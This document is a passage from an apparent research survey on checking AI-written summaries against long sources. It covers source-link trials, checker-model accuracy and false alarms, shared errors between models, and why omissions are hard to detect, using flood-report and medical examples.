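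*CAGE* (2026) reports the same fault in existing question-answering systems, which often cite documents that are on topic but don't support the claim. Asking for exact quotations doesn't solve this. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the quotations models attach to medical claims often don't support every detail. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models given a basic request for citations named the right document but quoted no supporting passage in about 13% of cases on one set of biomedical questions.

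A shorter linked passage is quicker to read but more likely to leave out something needed to check the summary sentence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, had four models answer questions about long documents and summarise some of them, citing numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. They compared only statements that cited about the same amount of text in total. Citations usually scored best with blocks of four to eight sentences and worst with blocks of one or two. Among statements by Llama 3.3 70B that cited 8 to 15 sentences in all, F1 rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. Part of this rise may come from the measure, since a large block is more likely than a single sentence to contain something relevant. But single sentences also leave out context. In one example, the model cited a sentence that named a person but not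 the next sentences, which explained how he was related to someone else.

A link to a paragraph with the key sentence highlighted is probably a good compromise for someone checking a summary. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) proposes that interfaces should also help readers see how a supported claim relates to its source text. That would be useful for inferences, which a reader may want to check more carefully than restatements.

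### Highlights in a 5,200-word story

Krishna and colleagues tested links on science fiction stories from the SQuALITY collection. They changed one clause in each of 50 human-written summaries, for example by swapping a name or adding a "not", and adjusted the rest of the summary so it didn't contradict the change. Annotators judged these clauses and unchanged ones, either with no help or with up to five sentences highlighted in the story. The researchers used SuperPAL to choose the highlights in one version and chose them by hand in another.

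| Highlights | Correct verdicts | Agreement (kappa) | Median time per clause | Median for the first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

At the start of a summary, SuperPAL's highlights saved annotators about half a minute per clause, and highlights the researchers chose by hand saved nearly a minute. The advantage disappeared as the annotators came to know the story. The overall median time was higher with SuperPAL than without highlights, so annotators may have lost time on later clauses by looking at irrelevant sentences. Better software would probably not have changed the main result, since even the hand-chosen highlights made no difference overall.

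Five annotators who had used highlights on AI-written summaries answered questions about the highlights. Four said they were sometimes useful, and one said simply that they were useful. The annotators liked them best when the summary copied the source almost word for word. One wrote that with inaccurate summaries "the hints were often a mess". This makes sense because a program that has to highlight something for an unfaithful claim will pick whatever looks most similar. Some highlights also lacked a character's name, so the annotator needed the surrounding story to know who was meant. Three of the five said the highlights weren't enough to reach a verdict, and the other two said they were enough only sometimes, for stories.

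The planted errors were clear-cut, and the annotators caught nearly all of them without help, which left little room for improvement. The result might have been different with subtler errors, but it isn't clear whether highlights would have helped or hurt. A highlight could draw attention to a small difference in wording, or it could make a claim look supported when the rest of the story undermines it.

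### Links in a 300-word medical note

Kambhamettu and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their participants, mostly patients and relatives, used summaries of about 150 words to answer questions about medical notes of around 300 words. Each summary appeared beside its note. In half of the tasks, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note.

GPT-4 had made real errors in some of the summaries, and the researchers wrote questions that a reader could answer only by noticing them. In one summary, GPT-4 wrote that the doctor had requested tests to monitor blood pressure, but the note contained only "Hypertension: Stable" and an instruction to continue the current treatment. A patient who doesn't know that hypertension means high blood pressure could read both texts and miss the contradiction.

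| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Correct answers, summaries that experts had corrected | 75% | 90% |
| Average time, summaries with errors | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The difference for corrected summaries could have been chance. The difference for summaries with errors was far too large to be chance, though it comes from 20 people and only about 40 answers in each condition. The questions were also deliberately tricky, so the 12.5% figure doesn't measure how often patients notice errors in ordinary reading.

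A 300-word note takes a little over a minute to read at an average speed. People without links spent more than twice that long and still usually got the answer wrong, so finding the passage can't have been their main difficulty. The links seem to have helped mostly by showing a plain phrase next to its technical equivalent. That is useful, but a checker with a 120-page report most needs help finding the right passage.

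To make the links fully reliable, the researchers had doctors check and correct the summaries and links, which typically took 10 to 25 minutes per pair of texts. For a note this short, reading the original would be much quicker.

### Links to several documents

Slobodkin and colleagues timed people as they judged whether the cited text fully supported a piece of AI-written text. For news summaries, a judgement took 47 seconds when the summary cited whole articles and 22 seconds when it cited short passages. The time fell by only about half, even though the average length of the cited text for each sentence fell from 844 tokens to about 75.

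These times cover only reading the cited text, which didn't fully support about 20% of the sentences with short links. If a checker also read the whole articles for those sentences, at another 47 seconds each, the average would rise from 22 seconds to about 31, and the saving would fall from just over half to a third. The missing detail is often next to the linked passage, so the true average is probably between 22 and 31 seconds.

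Guan found a similar pattern in news summaries. Annotators took 31 seconds to check a claim with passages cited by an ordinary model, 14 seconds with the short passages of *Attribute First* and 9 seconds with Guan's system. The drop from 14 to 9 seconds may come only from shorter citations, which averaged 22 tokens instead of 34. Guan's system also costs about eight times as much to run as a plain request and adds 65 seconds of machine time per summary. A reader who checks three claims saves about that much time compared with using the ordinary model's citations.

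Everyone in the 60-document trial by Xu and colleagues had links, so the trial can't show whether links help, but it does show what remains difficult with them. Arranging the documents by relevance, in a system called Summary Verification Space, did not significantly improve speed or accuracy on any of the three questions about support: which documents supported a sentence, which claim the documents contradicted, and which claim had no evidence either way. On the first question, people became more confident but not more accurate.

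### Why the trials disagree

Links helped greatly in some of these trials and not at all in another, and three differences probably explain most of this. One is the length of the source and how people used it. Almost all of Krishna and colleagues' annotators thought they had to read the whole story anyway, so a link could save only the time spent finding a passage again. In the news trials, people judged a claim against the cited text alone, so a shorter citation gave them less to read.

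Familiarity with the source also matters. An annotator who judges many clauses about one story gets to know it, while the patients answered only one question about each note. Their task was like judging the first claims of a summary, where highlights saved time in the story trial too.

The two trials also tested different kinds of claims on different readers. A professional reader can easily recognise a swapped name in a story, with or without a link, but a layperson may need help to see that a medical term contradicts a plain-language sentence. Claims that depend on the whole source are harder to support with links because no single passage settles them, and neither trial tested such claims separately.

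No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. None of the newer trials used a single long document. The story trial comes closest, but its stories were about one-seventeenth as long as a typical novel in *FABLES*.

Links could still save a lot of time when nobody has time to read the whole document. At the rates Slobodkin and colleagues measured, checking 24 linked sentences would take about nine minutes, while reading a novel takes over six hours. But about five of the 24 sentences would lack full support in the linked text. The checker could delete those sentences, make them vaguer, look for support near the linked passages, or read the whole novel, which may be the only way to establish that a claim has no support.

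### Whether links raise trust without checking

A link makes a sentence look well sourced even if nobody clicks on it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking may not have been the cause, since people who already had doubts were probably more likely to check.

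In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to use colour to encourage people to check AI answers against their sources. They had 26 creative professionals develop climate stories with a tool whose AI answers quoted research documents. Both versions of the tool had numbered badges that opened the source. One version also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the document, and clicking the underline opened the exact passage.

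| Average per person | Badges only | With coloured underlines |
|---|---|---|
| Times hovering over a citation | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Source documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Trust, on a seven-point scale | 4.6 | 5.1 |

The sixfold rise in hovering overstates the change in checking, because nearly 95% of the hovers were over the new underlines, which the other version didn't have. People hovered over the badges less than before. The increase in opened documents could easily have been chance, although people made significantly more visits of under 30 seconds.

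People hovered over yellow or red underlines about four times as often as green ones. When the researchers reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotations, they found 79 that were invented, attributed to the wrong source or reworded. The higher trust may have been partly justified, since about 94% of the 1,340 quotations were green. But a green underline meant only that the quoted words appeared in the document, and they might not support the AI's point. The study didn't measure whether people caught more errors.

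People seem more willing to look at evidence if they don't have to leave the page. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that only 10–28% of people clicked links to external sources in earlier studies. In its own study, which put the evidence on the fact-checking screen, about two-thirds of participants opened every document and almost all opened at least one for each claim. Ordinary readers would probably open fewer, because these participants had come to judge claims and the AI's explanations referred to the evidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites work in which people engaged more with evidence they could expand on the page.

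Trust may reduce checking. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to draft documents, those who trusted the tools more reported checking drafts less completely, while those who had seen errors reported checking more. The survey wasn't about links, and experienced users may have been skipping the parts they had good reason to think safe.

None of these studies shows that links make people miss more errors. In the story trial, accuracy fell by only one percentage point with SuperPAL's highlights, even though many of the highlights were wrong. In *Traceable Text*, people with links gave many more correct answers than people without them, who got seven out of eight wrong, but the two groups were about equally confident. But both trials required people to answer questions about the text. Missed errors are a more serious worry when someone reads a linked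 summary and never opens a link. For that reader, the links are no evidence that the summary is faithful, and showing the source passage beside the sentence is probably safer than numbered links.

### Contrary passages and missing points

Suppose a patient's record contains a 2019 letter that lists a penicillin allergy and a 2023 letter reporting that tests had ruled it out. A summary states that the patient is allergic to penicillin and links to the 2019 letter. The linked passage fully supports the claim, so a checker who reads only that passage will approve it, even though the 2023 letter contradicts it.

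Matching software makes this more likely because it looks for the passage most similar to the claim. Some systems also search for contradictions. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that shows supporting and contradicting excerpts for each claim in an AI answer. In one demonstration of a similar system, Summary Verification Space, a summary of eight articles described Hurricane Harvey as a Category 5 storm when it reached Texas, and the system highlighted two sentences that described it as Category 4.

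Such a search can still miss contrary passages. On a collection of news stories with conflicting reports, summaries from Guan's system presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for the method of Slobodkin and colleagues. If an interface shows no contrary passage, the source may still contain one that the software didn't find.

Omissions are a more basic problem because every link starts from something in the summary. Seeing which parts of the source have no links helps a little. In *Traceable Text*, readers can hold down a key to highlight every passage of the note that the summary links to, which leaves the rest unmarked. One layout in Summary Verification Space maps documents by topic and puts each summary sentence near its sources. For one collection of 60 business and science articles, the map showed a group of 26 science articles with no summary sentence nearby.

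This works when the unmarked part is small or falls into obvious groups. In a 300-word note, a reader can look through the few lines that remain. In the flood report, the links from a three-sentence summary would leave nearly all of the 120 pages unmarked, and the warning about the other two stations would look the same as the rest of the unmarked text.

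## Using a second model to check the summary

A source link leads a person to a passage, but the person still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. An automatic checker, usually a language model, also judges this. The best checkers catch most unfaithful claims, but they also reject many faithful ones. Because most claims in AI summaries are faithful, most of a checker's warnings can be false alarms.

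### Retrieving passages and testing them

Many checkers can take in only a short text, so software first has to pick out the passages to show them. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a typical version:

1. Software converts every sentence of the summary and the source into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
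2. For each summary sentence, it finds the source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
3. It adds up to two neighbouring sentences on each side, which turns each match into a short snippet.
4. The checker scores how well each snippet supports the summary sentence, and the software keeps the highest score.
5. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Step 4 tests one snippet at a time. This works for the claim that debris blocked the intake at Marsh Lane, because page 31 of the flood report is enough to check it. But the checker will probably reject the claim that two other stations could fail in the same way, even though it is faithful, because confirming it takes both page 31 and a later passage. Keeping only the highest score also hides contradictions, such as the later letter that ruled out a patient's penicillin allergy.

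Mujahid and colleagues ran six checkers this way on existing summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and sets of computer science papers. More context usually raised the scores. AlignScore, one of the six, gave the judgment summaries 0.36 out of 1 when given single sentences and 0.64 when given two neighbouring sentences on each side as well. MiniCheck gave the story summaries only 0.11 and 0.19 in the same two settings, although experts had written them. Nobody labelled these summaries for faithfulness, but it's hard to believe they were that bad. For stories and judgments, the checkers also tended to give lower scores to broad claims, which resemble many parts of the source without matching any one closely.

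In the stress test, GPT-4o edited the summaries in seven ways that should leave them faithful, such as paraphrasing, swapping in synonyms, or replacing a statement with an equivalent negative ("the pumps stayed off" might become "the pumps did not restart"). A sound checker's score should barely change, but all six checkers' scores changed to some degree. MiniCheck's were among the steadiest, though it had trouble with the negatives, especially in legal text. Only a program checked that the edits preserved the meaning, so a few of the drops in score may have been justified.

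In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) re-examined five checkers on 11 collections and found related biases against heavily paraphrased text and text that draws on distant parts of the source. A good summary of a long document usually has both features, so a checker with these biases may favour a worse summary that copies sentences from the source.

Better retrieval helps somewhat. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, divided long texts according to how their parts relate and used the same structure to combine the sentence scores, which improved several checkers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a checker given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source. However, their sources included news articles and retrieved passages, which are far shorter than books. For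 a typical novel in *FABLES*, 11% is about 10,000 words, much more than a handful of snippets.

### Giving the checker the whole source

With a large context window, a checker can receive the entire source and one claim, then decide whether the source supports it. This avoids a retrieval step that could miss relevant evidence, and lets the checker combine evidence from different pages. The main drawback is that the model must process the whole source again for each claim. Checking 24 claims separately against a 120,000-token novel means processing about 2.9 million tokens. Putting all 24 claims into one request avoids this repetition, but the model then has to search for evidence on all of them at once.

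Extra text can also reduce recall, which fell by 2 to 5 percentage points when Kumar and colleagues placed the true source among ten irrelevant documents. That loss is modest, but a long novel may be harder because its irrelevant chapters mention the same people as the relevant ones.

### Asking questions and comparing answers

Nguyen and colleagues built their checker, *LongSumEval*, around questions:

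1. A model writes 4 to 10 questions from the summary, with the answers that the summary gives.
2. The model answers the same questions from the source, or returns "unanswerable".
3. Software measures how similar the two answers to each question are, and counts a similarity of 0.6 or less as zero.
4. The average is the summary's faithfulness score.

For the flood summary, the answer to "What caused the failure?" is "poor maintenance" in the summary and "debris" in the source. A reviewer can see at once what is wrong, which a score alone wouldn't show. But ten questions can't test all 24 claims in a longer summary. Comparing answers by their words can also go wrong, since "debris" and "a blocked intake" can describe the same cause but share no words. Step 2 also still requires the model to find the answer in the source. When people reviewed a sample of the model's answers, one in eight of its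 "no answer" responses was wrong because the source did contain the information.

The scores' correlation with human judgements of faithfulness varied widely between collections. With the better of two models and answers compared by their words, the Kendall correlation was 0.67 to 0.68 in one news collection but only 0.19 to 0.31 in two others. It was 0.46 to 0.49 for scientific papers and 0.80 for patents, though the patent figure compares only six summarising systems. Government reports had the lowest correlation, 0.03 to 0.12, which could have been chance. The scientific papers were almost as long as the reports, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The figure for the reports is imprecise because it rests on 17 reports and 12 summarising systems. Both models were fairly small, and a stronger one would probably answer more of the questions correctly. Still, of these collections,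 the government reports are most like the flood report, and the method wasn't shown to be useful for checking faithfulness on them.

### Novels of up to 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel* directly tests how the length of the source affects checking. Its 600 test summaries cover stretches of Chinese and English books at four lengths, from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and half of them are flawed. Some of the flaws are real errors by older models. Newer models introduced the rest by rewriting human-written summaries to include one to three kinds of error, such as a wrong number or a reversed cause. The checker gives each summary a single consistency score, so the test measures whether it detects flawed summaries, but not whether it can find the faulty claim.

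The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5.

| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.785 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Majority vote of these three | 0.82 | 0.815 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse with length, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did not, so a longer source doesn't have to make a checker less accurate. The ranking is less certain than it looks. There were only 100 summaries at each of the two greatest lengths, and at 100,000 tokens the 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek and from 0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2. MiniCheck, which had led a well-known ranking based mostly on short sources, did no better than guessing even at 16,000 tokens. (A checker can score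 below 0.5 because the researchers counted an invalid response as wrong.)

Changing the method helped some models and hurt others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score at 100,000 tokens from 0.67 to 0.75 but lowered the score of an older DeepSeek model, V3, from 0.67 to 0.61. Retrieval made little difference to GPT-5.2 and made DeepSeek V3 no better than guessing. The retrieval method cut each summary into short segments and passed the summary only if every segment passed. Under that rule, a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of segments will reject a third of faithful 20-segment summaries.

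Training made the largest difference. The small model Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.48 to 0.76 at 100,000 tokens after training on more than 5,000 similar summaries. But the researchers created the training and test errors in the same way, so the model may do worse on other summaries.

Many of the failures they describe were false alarms. Models treated a rewording or a missing side detail as an error, or failed to connect a series of actions in the novel with the summary's general description of them. Sometimes a model's "correction" was identical to the original sentence. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, saw a similar pattern on four collections of long documents. Advanced checkers could catch more of the errors in older summaries, but they struggled with false alarms and fine-grained errors.

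The 0.83 figure may be too low as a guide to checking real summaries now, because the best current models are stronger than the ones in the table. But it may also be too high, because a summary with up to three kinds of planted error is probably easier to reject than one with a single small slip, and the errors good summarisers make are mostly small slips.

### Results from late 2026

The newest results come from LLM-AggreFact, a public test of 29,320 claims with human labels. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published model had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5% in mid-November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that combines three models, and it scored the same. On a sample of the claims, their system scored 80.0% and its strongest component alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

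Only 12% of these claims have a source of 800 words or more, so the test provides little evidence about books. On those longer sources, two of the component models scored about 74%, compared with about 80% on sources under 200 words. The two groups contain different kinds of text, so length may not be the reason for the gap. Bad labels also account for some of the 20% shortfall from a perfect score. Seo and colleagues found that about one claim in six was ambiguous or mislabelled in collections like these.

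### Why most flags can be false alarms

Balanced accuracy gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight, but in real summaries faithful claims are far more common. As a hypothetical example, suppose a checker is right about 83% of faithful claims and 83% of unfaithful ones, and 50 of 1,000 claims are unfaithful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 41.5 | 8.5 | 50 |
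| Faithful claims | 161.5 | 788.5 | 950 |
| All claims | 203 | 797 | 1,000 |

The checker flags about 203 claims, but only about 42 of them are unfaithful, so about four in five flags are false alarms. A checker that was right 90% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful claims would still raise 95 false alarms while catching 45 errors. Small models may be less accurate than that. In the collections that Zhang and colleagues reread, Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%.

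Flags also become less reliable as summarisers improve. If only 10 of 1,000 claims are unfaithful, the 83% checker flags about 177 claims, of which 8 are unfaithful. If 5% of claims are unfaithful, the checker would have to pass about 96% of faithful claims, while still catching 83% of unfaithful ones, for half its flags to be right.

Hobbs and Hinson publish results for each collection, so the same calculation can be done with real data. In the largest collection, about 8% of the claims were unsupported, and roughly a third of their system's 3,400 or so flags were right. The system was less prone to flag claims in news summaries, where it raised about 58 flags. Of these, 33 were right, but it missed 24 of the 57 unsupported claims. A checker's developer can, to some extent, accept more false flags in order to miss fewer unsupported claims, or the reverse, but reducing both requires a more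 accurate checker.

The illustrative checker is still useful to someone reviewing its flags. It cuts the claims to judge from 1,000 to 203, which takes 18 hours instead of 90 at the *FABLES* rate of 5.4 minutes per claim. About 1% of the claims it passes are errors, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

The saving in reading is much smaller. A summary with 24 claims would get about five flags, one of them correct. If errors are independent, fewer than one summary in 200 would get no flags, so the reviewer would have to open the source for almost every summary, and might have to read all of it to confirm a real error. A reviewer who has dismissed four false alarms in a row may also dismiss the real error. Hobbs and Hinson warn that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false flags.

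The example also shows why a checker's verdicts make a poor error rate. It flags 20% of the claims when only 5% are unfaithful.

### Critiques that help a person judge

A flag is easier to review if it comes with a reason. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models, now obsolete, to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ordinary errors in both AI and human summaries and errors that people had planted to mislead the reader. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the researchers concluded that a model may have relevant knowledge that it leaves out of its critique, so a critique that mentions no errors is weak evidence that there are none.

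Later tests of how people use such help have been less encouraging. The annotators in *STORYSUMM* and the clinicians in the study by Fox and colleagues tended to believe models' reports of errors, and the annotators accepted some false ones. In the trial by Bedi and colleagues, unexplained flags brought no clear benefit. So critiques can help people find errors, but false alarms with a plausible explanation may be harder to dismiss than unexplained flags.

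Asking the checker for evidence first seems to help. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell by about 14%. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models choose the better of two summaries with the same content. Padding one summary with repetition shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift fell to 2 points or less when the models had to write notes with quotations before scoring. The sources were under 1,200 tokens and the task was a comparison, so the numbers won't carry over to checking claims against a book. A quotation also shows the reviewer where to start checking, which matters more as the source gets longer.

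### Whether the checker shares the summariser's errors

All of this assumes that the checker's misses are unrelated to the summariser's mistakes. If both models misread the same passage in the same way, the checker will approve the error. In the illustrative example, if the checker missed half of the 50 unfaithful claims instead of 17%, three times as many errors would get through. The number of flags would fall only from 203 to about 187, so nobody would notice the problem from the flags.

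Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A checker from another company may therefore still miss some of the summarizing model's errors.

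Those models answered from memory, but a checker has the source. Kumar and colleagues tested three models on LLM-AggreFact with and without the source. The best balanced accuracy without it was 0.587, and the worst with it was 0.775. What a model learned in training therefore matters much less once it can read the source. It probably matters most when a summary adds background knowledge that isn't in the source, which the general-purpose checkers tested by Ding and colleagues usually accepted.

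A stronger checker should help more than one that is just a different model from the summariser. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested models on pairs of answers in which the correct choice was the one written with a user's feedback. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 81% of the time and Qwen3-8B 68%. When a larger model wrote them, Gemini and the larger model each chose correctly only about 54% of the time, close to chance. The test didn't measure faithfulness to a source, but the results suggest that the best summariser available will be the hardest to check, because there is no much stronger model to check it.

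In *LongNovel*, a majority vote of three models did no better than the best model alone. This isn't further evidence that the models share errors, because the other two were weaker. Even if the three models' errors at 100,000 tokens had been independent, the vote would have been right only about 84% of the time, compared with 83% for DeepSeek V4 Flash alone. A test with 100 summaries can't detect a difference that small.

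Models may also judge their own writing too leniently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured their own model's answers to medical questions, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more reasoning effort did not reduce the bias. Some of the apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a question hard enough for a model to answer wrongly is also hard for it to judge, whoever wrote the answer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites one study that found self-preference when the prompt was about style but none when it was about facts. Checking a claim against a source concerns facts, so misreadings that both models share seem a more serious problem than self-preference.

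Shared errors do the most harm when no person is involved, such as when a system automatically revises a summary until it passes the checker. Nguyen and colleagues revised summaries using their question-based checker and raised the faithfulness scores of low-scoring summaries by 28% to 47%. The same checker scored the summaries before and after revision, so any error it couldn't detect would have remained without lowering the score. Having people check a small sample of claims, both passed and flagged, would show how many such errors remain.

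## Why omissions are hard to see

Checking a summary's claims against the source does not reveal what the summary leaves out, such as the flood report's warning about the uninspected intakes at two other stations. Reviewers of medical summaries have often found omissions at least as common as invented statements, though the counts depend heavily on what the reviewers treated as an omission.

### Salient and not covered

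An omission is source content that the summary leaves out even though it is salient, meaning that it deserves a place there. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *OmitEHR* for summaries of hospital stays. They treat the salience of a sentence in the record as the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary.

Which details matter in a summary depends on who will read it and why. For example, a council might want one summary of a flood report for a budget officer and another for a safety inspector.

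| In the report | Missing from the budget officer's summary | Missing from the safety inspector's summary |
|---|---|---|
| New pumps will cost £4 million | Omission | Acceptable |
| Debris blocked the intake | Acceptable | Omission |
| Two other stations have uninspected intakes of the same kind | Arguable | Omission |
| The committee met nine times | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The third row is arguable for the budget officer because inspections and repairs may cost money, even if the committee gives no figure. If the request is only "summarise this report", nobody has decided which column applies. The same problem arises in hospitals. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool that used one fixed prompt for every department. They think the fixed prompt caused some of the tool's omissions,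 because emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a record.

Whether a point is important enough to include also depends on how much room the summary has. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 label a source sentence as an omission if a good summary should have kept it and the AI summary didn't cover it. GPT-5 gave this label to 9% to 11% of sentences in two collections of short sources, and to 44% to 61% in three collections where the source was about 7 to 13 times as long as the summary. For the longest hospital records, which averaged 359 sentences, that makes about 219 omissions from a summary of roughly 36 sentences. Many of those sentences repeat each other, but a summary that short could still hardly have covered them all. A stricter test would count a missing point as an omission only if the reader would give up something already in the summary to make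 room for it.

Even with the source in front of them, experts disagree about what counts as an omission. Lin and colleagues showed two clinicians 250 possible omissions from 25 AI summaries. At least one clinician accepted 141 of them, but both accepted only 71. They agreed on 72% of the candidates, with a kappa of about 0.45. Written criteria probably help. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much certain details of a consultation mattered, the kappa was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them. However, the models and most of the details also differed between the two tests.

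A summary can also cover a point only partly. It might mention that a patient has a chronic lung disease but not that her breathing had been getting worse for three days. In the study by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians labelled 300 sentences from patients' records as directly included in a summary, indirectly related to it or absent. They agreed on 81% of the sentences.

### Compression, missing topics and missing qualifications

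Most of what a summary leaves out is legitimately cut for length. A reader who asks for three sentences on the flood doesn't expect the dates of the hearings or the names of the witnesses, so leaving them out doesn't count as an omission.

The warning about the other two stations is a missing topic. The summary doesn't mention it, so the reader doesn't know that the committee raised it.

A missing qualification is less obvious, because the summary does cover the topic. Suppose the committee writes:

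> Both repaired pumps passed their tests in April. The tests took place at low water, and we cannot say how the pumps would perform in a flood.

A model condenses this to "Engineers repaired both pumps, which passed their tests in April." Every claim is faithful even under the strictest definition, because the committee states it. But many readers will conclude that the station is ready for the next storm, which the committee expressly declined to say. Overgeneralised findings can mislead in a similar way, but a strict checker can reject them because their wording is broader than the source's, whereas the wording here matches.

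A checker is much more likely to find the qualification if it appears near the linked sentence. If it comes right after the sentence about the tests, a checker who follows the link and reads one sentence further will see it. But if the committee mentions the low water only in an appendix sixty pages later, the link won't help, and the checker will probably pass the claim.

### What the claims cannot reveal

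Two versions of the flood report could be identical except that only one contains the warning about the other stations. A model could write the same three-sentence summary of both. The summary's five claims would get the same verdicts against either version, because none of them is about the other stations. But the summary omits the warning only if the report contained it, so even accurate verdicts can't show whether the warning was left out. This is true whether a person judges every claim, judges a sample, follows source links or uses a second model.

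Someone who reads only the summary has even less to go on, since the text looks the same whether or not something was left out. An unfaithful claim does appear in the summary, so a reader might find it odd and look it up. Lin and colleagues say the difficulty is that there is no fixed set of claims to verify. Fox and colleagues similarly argue that an automatic checker asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to compare with the source.

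That argument covers only the verdicts, though, and a person who checks claims also sees parts of the source. A checker who has to read all 120 pages before rejecting a claim as unsupported will also read the warning. They may not notice it if they are looking only for evidence about one claim, but they are much more likely to than a checker who jumps to a linked passage or searches for a keyword. Shortcuts for checking claims therefore reduce the chance of finding an omission by accident.

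### Gaps that do show

Some omissions are easy to see because the template or the summary itself leads the reader to expect what is missing. If a hospital's template has a heading for allergies and the space under it is empty, a doctor will notice. A reader will also notice if a summary mentions four recommendations but lists only three.

If the allergies heading is empty, the record may still contain nothing about allergies, or the model may have missed an entry, and readers can only find out which by checking the record. If the model writes "no known allergies" under the heading instead, readers have a claim they can check, but the summary no longer looks as if anything is missing.

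Readers can also use their own knowledge to notice omissions. An emergency doctor knows that a visit normally includes an examination, and a councillor who attended the hearings may remember the argument about the other stations. This doesn't help with surprises, which are often the main reason to read a report, and it helps little when the summary covers part of the expected content. If a summary describes several findings from an examination but leaves out a heart murmur, it still looks complete. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, AI-written notes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients had reported, even when the notes were otherwise detailed, so a note's length and detail are weak evidence that it is complete.

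Readers can sometimes notice a gap because another part of the note depends on the missing fact. Doctors' notes often state a fact twice, for instance in the examination section and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. Fox and colleagues built 61 test notes by removing a fact's main statement and leaving the second mention. In 55 of them, the remaining mention was under a different heading. A reader who compares the sections could see that the diagnosis relies on a finding missing from the examination section. This arguably isn't an omission, since the fact is still in the note, but a doctor who reads only the examination section would miss it.

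People can overlook even visible gaps. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) of missing words in radiology reports. Readers could detect these omissions from the report alone, but twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of them, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

All these cases depend on something besides the summary's claims, such as a template, the reader's knowledge or a mismatch between two sections. Without these, the argument holds. The flood summary has no headings, introduces no list and reads smoothly, so a reader new to the subject has no reason to suspect that a warning is missing.

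### How often medical summaries leave things out

In August and September 2024, ten physicians tried a summarising tool on recent patient records and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Kahl and colleagues collected the comments and counted 46 reports of missing information and 5 of invented or wrong information. In one case the summary didn't mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes did. The researchers also counted 71 positive comments and 27 about the tool's small context window, which in one case let it read only two notes.

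These are counts of what physicians chose to write, so the ratio of 46 to 5 is not a ratio of error rates. A physician who opens a record with a question in mind will notice when the summary doesn't answer it, but may miss a plausible-sounding invented detail unless they happen to look it up. The tool used the original GPT-4 of March 2023, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so newer tools should omit less for lack of space.

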